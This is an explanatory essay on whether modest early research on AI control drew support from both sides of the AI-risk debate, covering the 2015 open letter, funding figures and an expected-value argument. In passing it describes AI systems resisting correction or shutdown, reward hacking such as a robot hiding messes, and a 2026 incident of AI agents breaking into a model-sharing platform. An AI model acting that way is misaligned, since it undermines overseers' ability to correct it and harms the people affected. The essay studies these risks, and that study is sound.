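# Can early, modest research on controlling AI win support from both sides of the risk debate?

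## The 2015 claim that both sides agreed

The control problem is how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems under human direction when they may come to surpass the people directing them. People who have thought about it disagree sharply over how much it matters. The worried think that a failure could end in human extinction, and that the risk is high enough to need action now. The sceptics think such a catastrophe is very unlikely, very distant, or a distraction from more ordinary problems.

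In May 2015 the American writer Scott Alexander claimed that both sides of the AI risk debate recommended starting a small research effort on control early, without public panic or a ban on AI research. AI has become far more capable since then, and some people who worry about the risk now want bans. This raises the questions of what the two sides agreed on in 2015, whether the arguments for it hold for each side, and how much of the agreement remains.

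### Superintelligence and the control problem

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014. The title refers to AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that such a system would by default be very hard to control. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) picked out two claims that the argument mainly depends on.

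The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could have the sole aim of counting the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that whatever a system's final goal, some intermediate goals will help it get there, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, they imply that a very capable system with a badly chosen goal has reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it, even if it isn't malicious. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy", which might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

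An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and do better the next time, which is a large part of why people worried about these risks want research on controlling AI done before the systems that need it are built.

How far before depends on a further idea. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too fast for people to correct mistakes on the way. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965: designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Bostrom put this as a ratio:

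rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first, human developers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Growth is exponential if effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, but it can stall if recalcitrance rises steeply.

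Brundage thought the book made a persuasive case for taking the possibility seriously, but that it "hardly settles the issue", and he collected three doubts. The economist Robin Hanson held that intelligence means having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found little evidence that putting more effort into a technology reliably speeds up its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, suggested that machines might hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, perhaps the same one human intelligence faces.

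In the 2015 debate, "AI control" can mean work on the control problem in general. The phrase later also became the name of a narrower research field, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their overseers.

### Warnings, a letter and a backlash

These ideas had circulated for years among a few institutes and online communities before they reached newspapers in 2014. That May, the Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, made the case by comparing AI to an alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply that it should call when it got here, but the four wrote that this was roughly the human response to AI. They could name only four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the question.

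Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. In December, BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported an interview in which Hawking predicted that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. By contrast, Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long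 time".

The first organised attempt to bring the camps together followed within weeks. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, invited about 70 researchers to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days from 2 January 2015. It kept reporters out so that people could speak candidly. Tegmark circulated a draft letter meant to find common ground between those who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and those who thought a one-sided press was maligning their field. The institute published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January.

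The letter is mild. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached research agenda ran from law and economics to computer security. The letter itself does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its darkest passage concerns "potential pitfalls". More than 70 people had signed by the first day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The total has since passed 11,000. Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and one of the earliest people to work on the control problem. Three people the press was presenting as sceptics also signed: Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory;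 Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft; and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI.

This is good but limited evidence of agreement, because the text was broad enough for people to sign for quite different reasons. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports the reasons of Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to both the letter and the agenda. He wanted to calm the public and draw attention to near-term faults, such as a mortgage lender's software that digs too far into an applicant's data. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". He saw research on superintelligence as a job for "a few people", who might first work out whether the problem was well defined, much as theoretical physicists calculate the effects of some remote cosmic disaster. Musk signed the same letter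 and on 15 January gave $10 million for research in support of it, citing scenarios from which civilisation does not recover. The *Popular Science* writer had told readers that the institute felt no particular urgency about superintelligence, and had to add a correction.

Tegmark seems to have accepted this looseness as necessary for getting anything done. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he wrote that he was less interested in what people think about AI than in what they do about it.

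The press took the opposite approach and tallied who was worried and who was not. After Bill Gates voiced concern at the end of January, Erik Sofge responded in Popular Science with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). Sofge had questioned LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of the start-up Vicarious, and concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them. In February the news site Fusion ran a profile of Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, which is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. In March, *Fortune* magazine published Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015). In May the technologist Ramez Naam wrote *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) for the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution. Naam pointed out that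 Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and contrasted them with four people who were: Etzioni, LeCun, Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University.

These articles were mostly about who had standing to speak. When they discussed substance, they tended to stress how limited existing AI was. Brundage considered this irrelevant, because Bostrom had argued that keeping a superintelligence safe might be hard enough to justify research even if superintelligence was decades away. Sofge came close to conceding this near the end of his article, where he wrote that the difference between panic and caution "is a matter of degree".

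### Alexander's essay

Alexander replied to Naam within the month with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It opens with a list to counter Naam's. To qualify, a person had to be a highly cited professor or a respected scientist in industry, work in AI, and have made strong statements about a near-term singularity (the point at which machines surpass human thought), extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

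Twelve people met the test. Two of them, Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, were dead. Turing had expected machines to take control eventually. The ten living researchers included Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. Russell compared controlling AI to containing a fusion reaction, which fusion researchers treat as a central part of their own field.

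The list refuted the claim that no real expert was worried. It is weaker evidence of support for control research, because a strong view about superintelligence was enough to get someone on it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected intelligent machines to end human dominance by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, thought scientists and the public should discuss the subject but mostly declined to give opinions on it.

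Alexander did not want to settle the matter with competing lists. The sceptics he read repeatedly argued that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path to get there, and that demanding bans on AI research was idiotic. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the worried camp did too. Several of them, including Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did in a survey Bostrom had helped to run, so timing could not be what divided the two sides.

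In the passage that people remember, Alexander wrote that the sceptics thought that although someone should set "a couple of bright people" to work on the first stages of the problem, nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers, his word for the worried, insisted that although nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, someone should get a couple of bright people to start working. The two positions have the same content and differ only in whether they stress the warning against overreaction or the call for research.

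He relied mainly on LeCun and Horvitz to show that sceptics agreed. Both had allowed that even a remote risk deserved some thought in advance. Ng, one of the sceptics the press quoted most, fits the claim less well because he refused to begin the work at that point. He had told Fusion that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, and that such work was "just not productive" at present.

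Alexander was not a neutral observer either. He had followed the subject since about 2007, referred to people worried about AI risk as "we", and thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for help with the essay. Within days, the institute responded with *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), which summarised the essay as finding that researchers think hype is bad and research into risks is good. Viktoriya Krakovna co-founded the institute, so her summary shows that the worried side welcomed the claim, but it is not independent evidence that Alexander described the sceptics' views accurately.

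### Four conditions

Alexander's mirrored sentences combine four claims: some research should be done, it should start now, there should be no bans, and there should be no alarm. A person can accept one and reject another, so they should be considered separately.

"Some research" meant very little spending by industry standards. The charity evaluator GiveWell's overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Musk's gift was five times their combined budgets. Google had paid about $500 million for DeepMind the year before.

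"Begun now" meant working on systems that did not exist and that both sides agreed nobody knew how to build. Ng rejected this condition, and the essay is slightly inconsistent about it. Alexander wrote that the real difference between the camps was when to start preparing, but a few lines later he described both as starting immediately.

Institutions worried about AI at the time were explicit that they did not want to ban research. The Future of Life Institute told a critic that its movement did not aim to slow AI research, but to ensure that it could continue by guaranteeing that AI stayed beneficial. Musk's talk of oversight went further, but still fell well short of a ban.

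Researchers wanted "no alarm" partly out of self-interest. Bengio told Popular Science, for *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), that he feared talk of extinction would confuse the public and put off students and investors, and that "crazy people" who believed it might target researchers like him. Alexander worried that hype would set off a backlash just as the preliminary work was getting started. But the most famous people worried about AI had already raised the alarm. Musk had compared developing AI to summoning a demon, Hawking had warned that it could end the human race, and much of the hostile coverage was a response to them. To the extent that the agreement Alexander described held, it was between AI researchers and a few small institutes.

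Alexander had one large reservation. He granted that people disagreed very seriously about how quickly anyone needed to act, and the disagreement seemed to depend mostly on whether they expected a hard takeoff. If AI improves gradually, "We'll deal with the problem when we come to it" is a reasonable policy, because engineers will see early failures in weak systems and fix them. A few researchers working ahead of time are then a modest extra precaution. If a hard takeoff is coming, people will have only what they have learned about control by the time it starts. Alexander saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions on the risk understood this second possibility. Someone who takes it seriously can accept a couple of bright people working on the problem as a start, but has little reason to think they are enough.

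## What counts as early, modest technical work

Nobody can check a research programme against Alexander's phrase "couple of bright people". A check requires tests for "technical", "early" and "modest". Each word can be read loosely or strictly, and the same work can meet the loose reading but not the strict one.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety work and defined "technical" strictly. An area had to deal with the model's design and behaviour, the tests people run on it, or the hardware, monitoring tools and access controls around it. Governance, policy and social effects were left out. A looser reading includes any expert study of how to keep AI safe, including work by lawyers and economists. The easiest way to classify a piece of work is by its output. A method, a measurement or a piece of software is technical on both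 readings, but a proposed rule for companies is technical only on the looser one.

Research is early in the loose sense if it comes before superintelligence, as all research so far does. It is early in the strict sense only while no existing system can exhibit the failure it addresses, which researchers can check by trying to reproduce that failure in a working system.

"Modest" can mean small in absolute terms, say a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars a year, or small as a share of global AI spending. In 2015 the same work counted as modest under both definitions, but AI spending has since grown so much that a research program can be large in absolute terms and still be a small share of the total.

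### The research agenda of 2015

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the agenda attached to the Future of Life Institute's open letter. It is only loosely technical, since it begins with labour-market forecasts, liability for self-driving cars and the law on autonomous weapons before turning to computer science, which it divides into verification, validity, security and control.

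Verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification. Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. For an AI agent, the proof would show that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with such a proof could still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is a poor statement of what people wanted.

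Validity, or "Did I build the right system?", covers the second possibility. The agenda gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers told it to clean up as much dirt as possible, when they should have asked for a clean floor. It empties its dirt container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again.

Security concerns outsiders who try to manipulate a system, while control concerns what people can do after a mistake: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

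The agenda then revisits the four topics for future systems with human-like breadth. Control is harder for these systems because instrumental convergence gives them a reason to avoid shutdown. The agenda calls systems that lack this tendency "corrigible", and judges that both theoretical and practical work on them was already feasible. This was early work in the strict sense, since no system in 2015 was capable enough to resist its operators.

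The agenda argued that the probability of such systems only had to be "non-negligible" to justify some research, just as a modest investment in home insurance makes sense if there is a non-negligible chance of the house burning down. Confident dismissals had a poor record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument is a good reason to do some research, but it doesn't limit the research to a modest amount. A sensible premium depends on the value of the house and the chance of a fire, so anyone who raises their estimate of either should be willing to pay more.

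The agenda also shows that the agreement was older than Alexander's essay. In 2008–09 a panel of the main American association of AI researchers reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Good had described, but its members shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. In 1994 Etzioni, whom the press counted among the sceptics in 2015, wrote with Daniel Weld that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

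### Five problems with a cleaning robot

Many items on the 2015 agenda were topics rather than experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues picked five problems they thought researchers could start testing at once. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, had been Ng's colleague at Baidu the year before.

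Their subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might switch off its cameras, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out more.
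- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask a person about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking occur when designers specify the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when designers know the right objective but checking the robot's work against it takes too many resources to do often. Even with a correct objective, a system can go wrong while exploring as it learns, or under distributional shift, when it meets conditions unlike those it trained in.

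The problems are harder than the examples suggest. A designer who is worried about the vase can penalise the robot for breaking it, but can't list everything else it might damage. A more general fix is to penalise change itself, measured by how far the room is from its starting state. But this gives the robot a reason to resist all change, including changes made by people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. That is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested having a simulated agent move a block past a set of vases, with a new layout on every attempt and no instructions about the vases, to see whether it could learn to leave them alone.

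Working on these problems doesn't require a view on superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that extreme scenarios are unnecessary and can lead to speculative discussions that lack precision. It places MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a separate "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning. A cleaning robot that hides messes is a defective product, so a company has a reason to fix it even if everyone there thinks talk of extinction is silly.

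The robot that covers up a mess shows the same underlying fault as Armstrong's example of the concrete coffins. It satisfies its literal objective in a way its designer never intended. A sceptic and a worried researcher could therefore run the same experiment for different reasons, though only the worried researcher needs the result to carry over to far more capable systems.

### Money and staff

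Musk's $10 million funded less research than the headlines suggested. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the institute set aside about $6 million for a first round, which Musk required it to spread evenly over three years, or about $2 million a year. Applicants had asked for nearly $100 million in total. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that grew out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund all the proposals its reviewers had judged strongest.

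The programme gave about $7 million to 37 projects and held back another $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Kumar (2015) describes several of the projects in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Three teams studied how AI systems could learn people's preferences by watching them. MIRI received a grant to work on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values, and a group at Carnegie Mellon University received one to make AI systems explain their decisions. Other grants went to a study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons and a policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, so the first large sum for control research was again awarded under the loose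 reading of "technical".

The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the neural-network approach behind most later progress, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

Estimates for the following years vary with what people count. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) collects several, including a range for 2020 from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. For 2025 and 2026, the best guide is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists the main philanthropic funders with a figure for each. The last two rows of the table give the totals of its figures.

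| Year | Estimated spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $4 million | MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and one year of Musk's first round |
| 2017 | about $9 million | AI safety as a whole |
| 2019 | about $40 million | donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does most good |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord's estimate for reducing AI risk |
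| 2025 | about $550 million | main philanthropic funders |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion, expected | main philanthropic funders |

The recent totals are rough. They count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they include policy work and training as well as technical research. Another version of the list, from the funding platform Manifund, has different figures for individual funders but nearly the same totals. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for about $400 million of the 2025 figure. A single organisation can now receive more than the whole field did in 2015. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that one research non-profit had received commitments worth three times Musk's gift.

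Staff numbers have grown more slowly. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. These figures are probably too low, because they mostly cover organisations that describe their work as AI safety and miss many academics. Of the two institutes that dominated the field in 2015, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 and MIRI turned from technical work to advocacy.

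All of this is tiny compared with the AI industry's spending. The largest American technology companies spent several hundred billion dollars in 2025 on data centres and other capital projects, much of it for AI. Philanthropic funding for safety was well under one per cent of that. Companies also pay for their own safety teams, which the totals leave out. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that four companies' teams cost about $32 million in 2023, by multiplying estimated team sizes by typical salaries and doubling the result for overheads. It put OpenAI's share at between $3 million and $20 million. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that year.

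Most of the philanthropic money comes from people who were worried about AI risk long before AI became prominent. The *AI safety funder bulletin* found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been giving for years, and that people who became worried recently have not yet given much. Sceptics may have agreed in 2015 that someone should do the research, but they seem to have left most of the funding to people who were worried.

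### What the research covers now

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of current technical work. They invited 515 researchers, and between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated areas they knew well. Each area received two scores from one to five. Importance was agreement that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. Tractability was agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The ranking then multiplied the averages:

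promise = importance × tractability

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came next (20.22), followed by tests for deception and scheming (20.19). Monitoring of AI agents, which carry out long tasks without constant supervision, scored 19.70, and tests of hacking ability scored 19.13. Theoretical work on why machine learning behaves as it does mostly scored near the bottom.

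The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area. The organisers also recruited mainly researchers who had written about these topics, so the survey can't show what sceptics would fund. It is better evidence of optimism within the field, since 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area four or more for both importance and tractability.

The tractability question also shows how far the scale has shifted. In 2015, Musk's entire gift to the field was $10 million. Ten years later, O'Brien and colleagues treated that sum as a practical increment for one of 105 areas. Giving every area that much would cost $1.05 billion over two years, and some areas would need more. Respondents rated controlling access to AI systems at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and the survey suggests that this kind of security work needs larger programmes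 lasting several years.

The two-year limit also counts against research that is early in the strict sense. One example is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. It scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability.

### Hard cases

Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, is technical by any definition. Some of it also looks tractable. Testing and applying existing methods scored 4.00 on this measure, and understanding how language models reason scored 3.50. But interpretability may also help people build stronger models. One respondent raised this worry about forecasting new abilities, and it applies at least as well here, because engineers who understand a model are better placed to improve it. Still, a definition that excluded everything useful to AI developers would also exclude the cleaning-robot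 problems, which appeal to sceptics in large part because they are useful.

Work on off switches can be technical or political. Fitting a switch is easy. The research problem, which the corrigibility work in the 2015 agenda addresses, is to design a capable system that won't try to stop anyone from using it. A law requiring off switches would be a policy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors, lists off switches among the restrictions on AI that he wants to support, alongside speed limits and veto committees. A sceptic could back the research and oppose the law without contradiction.

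Evaluations of dangerous abilities rank highly, but they don't fit the definition as well as other highly ranked work might. They are technical and fairly cheap, but most need an existing model to test, so they are rarely early in the strict sense. They can also lead to restrictions. In 2015 Open Philanthropy guessed that technical research was particularly unlikely to increase regulation, because people would see less need for it if computer scientists were visibly paying attention to the risks. That was plausible for work on cleaning robots that might break vases or misuse mops. But a finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon gives regulators a reason to act, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that developers can have an incentive to understate their models' abilities to meet regulatory standards. Someone who supported control research on the understanding that it would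 never slow AI down could reasonably object to these evaluations.

The last case is a safety team inside a company that is racing to build stronger models. If we judge work by its output, the team's research counts whoever funds it, though the rest of the company's work does not. The effects of that research are harder to separate from those of the company's other work. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists training models on human feedback, which OpenAI developed, among the companies' contributions to safety, and the same technique helped turn language models into popular products. A sceptic may see that as a success, while a worried person may think the team has sped up the race despite being set up to make it safer.

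### Early and modest in 2026

By the strict test, much of this work is no longer early. Reward hacking was already starting to fail that test in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues noted that AI agents were exploiting bugs to win video games. The failures are now much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was investigated by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their aims. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Researchers can now study real cases of agents getting around restrictions. The work that is still strictly early concerns systems whose output people could no longer check at all.

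Whether the work is still modest depends on what people meant by "modest" when they agreed to it. Philanthropic spending in 2025 was more than a hundred times the 2015 figure, even allowing for the wider range of work it covers. That goes well beyond what sceptics accepted if they agreed to a couple of bright people working on the problem, but they have less reason to object if they agreed to a precaution that was small relative to the size of the industry.

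Funding for safety research now depends on the AI industry as well. Stan reported in September that the next wave of funding would not arrive until AI companies listed on the stock market, and Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, also have much of their wealth invested in AI. One person Chen consulted thought a crash might not matter much for safety, because funding the research would be much less valuable then.

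## Why some sceptics support the research and others refuse

People worried about AI risk have mostly paid for control research, but several prominent sceptics have also argued for it. They say that a catastrophe is unlikely, but the loss would be enormous and the research is cheap. Other sceptics are not persuaded. Their reasons include that more pressing problems are short of money and that they distrust the companies issuing the warnings.

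### A small chance of an enormous loss

Horvitz made the argument most directly, in a radio interview that Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015. He doubted that the software of the day, such as a virtual receptionist, could lead to anything that took over the world, and compared this to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. But he thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of it made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive". The interviewer said that Horvitz and other scientists had already been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself.

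LeCun made a similar statement in the same period. He said people still needed to think about an AI uprising, design precautionary measures and establish guidelines, even if it was very unlikely and very far in the future. His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was in wide use. His statement clearly supports preparing early, but its support for technical research is less clear, because an ethics panel produces guidelines rather than methods.

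Two writers from outside the field reasoned the same way. The Economist's 2014 review of *Superintelligence* was mostly sceptical, but the reviewer thought that introducing a second intelligent species would be important enough to deserve hard thinking, even if the prospect was remote. Martin Ford, whose book *Rise of the Robots* (2015) is mostly about jobs, put the odds very low for the foreseeable future and suggested applying something like Dick Cheney's "1 Percent Doctrine". As vice-president, Cheney had argued that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

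Ford's comparison is memorable, but it makes the argument worse. Treating 1% as a certainty takes the probability out of the calculation altogether, and someone who was certain of a catastrophe would want far more than a small research effort. The version that Horvitz gave keeps the probability in and weighs it against the stakes. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The chance of a catastrophe is small but greater than zero.
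2. The loss would be vast.
3. The research is cheap.
4. The research would make the catastrophe at least slightly less likely.

People who make the argument usually don't state the fourth premise, although a sceptic has better grounds for disputing it than any of the others.

### When the research pays

The four premises correspond to four quantities. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the research, r the share of that risk which the research would remove, L the size of the loss and C the cost of the work. The research is worth its cost if

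p × r × L > C

The left-hand side is the expected benefit, meaning the average gain over many repetitions of the same gamble. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the research pays:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose, for example, that a research programme costs $10 million and would remove 0.1% of the risk. Suppose also that the loss would be $100 trillion, which is a very low figure for human extinction because the world economy produces more than that in a year. Then r × L is $100 billion, and the threshold is $10 million ÷ $100 billion, or 0.01%.

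A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried person who puts it at 10% both have estimates above that threshold, so both should support the research even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. This arithmetic is behind Alexander's mirrored sentences, and it explains how the agreement could be real without either side having persuaded the other.

But the result depends just as much on r. If the programme would remove only 0.0001% of the risk, the threshold rises to 10%. The sceptic should then refuse, and the worried person only breaks even.

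| Share of the risk removed | Probability at which a $10 million programme breaks even | Expected benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Expected benefit if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 0.0001% | 10% | $100,000 | $10 million |

Nobody knows the value of r. Past technologies give some evidence about how often they failed and how much damage the failures did, but there is very little evidence on how much a research grant lowers the chance of an event that has never happened. Two people could agree about the odds of a catastrophe and still disagree about the research because one thinks it is useless. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars is best read as a claim about r, since he was saying that the work would not be productive yet. r can also be negative, if the research mainly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. In that case, a higher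 estimate of the danger makes the research look worse.

Refusing on the basis of p alone is harder. To refuse on that basis in the first row of the table, a sceptic would need to be more than 99.99% sure there will be no catastrophe. Even someone whose own estimate is zero should allow for being mistaken. If there is a 1% chance that the worried are right, and they put the risk at 10%, that alone adds 0.1% to the sceptic's estimate, which is ten times the threshold. The formula only determines whether a given programme is worth starting, though, and two people who both support it may still disagree widely about how much to spend.

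### Pascal's mugging

The first reader to comment on Alexander's essay wrote that AI risk seemed "rather like Pascal's Mugger", Yudkowsky's name for an idea that Bostrom later turned into a short story. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. Pascal, who always follows the expected value, gives him the wallet. The story suggests that something is wrong with any method of reasoning that lets a big enough promise make up for having no evidence.

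Other readers answered that the probability isn't tiny, because a number of researchers in the field take the danger seriously. They also argued that a mugger can return with the same threat every day, whereas people could in principle solve the control problem once and for all. This second answer isn't very reassuring, because researchers can also ask for more money every year, as those in this field have.

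The first answer is right that 0.1% is an ordinary probability, and people buy insurance against less likely events. But a funder should care about p × r, the chance that this particular programme prevents the catastrophe, which in the example is one in a million for a sceptic at 0.1%. That sounds much more like a mugging, but people act on smaller chances without anyone calling them irrational. The chance of dying on a ten-mile car journey in the United States is well below one in a million, and most people put on a seat belt.

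In the second row of the table, the same sceptic's chance of making a difference falls to one in a billion, which is too low to justify paying. By this arithmetic, research that costs $10 million and might prevent a $100 trillion loss needs at least a one in ten million chance of making a difference. The argument differs from the mugger's because the size of the loss is fixed, while the mugger can always answer a doubt with a larger promise.

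The charge has more force against people who count everyone who might ever live. Bostrom did this in a 2013 paper and found that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives. With stakes that large, almost any project can pass the test, even if nobody has reason to think it would work. Sceptics who support modest research don't need such figures, and they can avoid the problem by counting only losses they would count in any other cost-benefit calculation.

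### Safety as ordinary engineering

Some sceptics support the research for a different reason, which doesn't depend on a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the disaster stories rest on two odd assumptions. The first is that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. The second is that the machine could outwit everyone yet fail to understand what people meant by their instructions. Pinker wrote that in practice engineers develop AI like any other technology, in small steps, with many requirements to meet at once and constant testing and adjustment.

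The second assumption is weaker than Pinker suggests. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue something else, just as a student can know what an exam is for and cheat anyway. The first assumption is about how engineers behave, and Pinker supported it with a remark by Stuart Russell, who is on the other side of the debate. Russell had said that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it building bridges. Both men think safety should be part of the job. Pinker infers that engineers will take care of it, while Russell complains that AI researchers have not yet made it part of theirs.

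LeCun has used the same kind of comparison for years. In a half-joking Facebook post, he said that building robots that take over the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, wrote a reply to the post. In October 2026, LeCun told a panel in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than making jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

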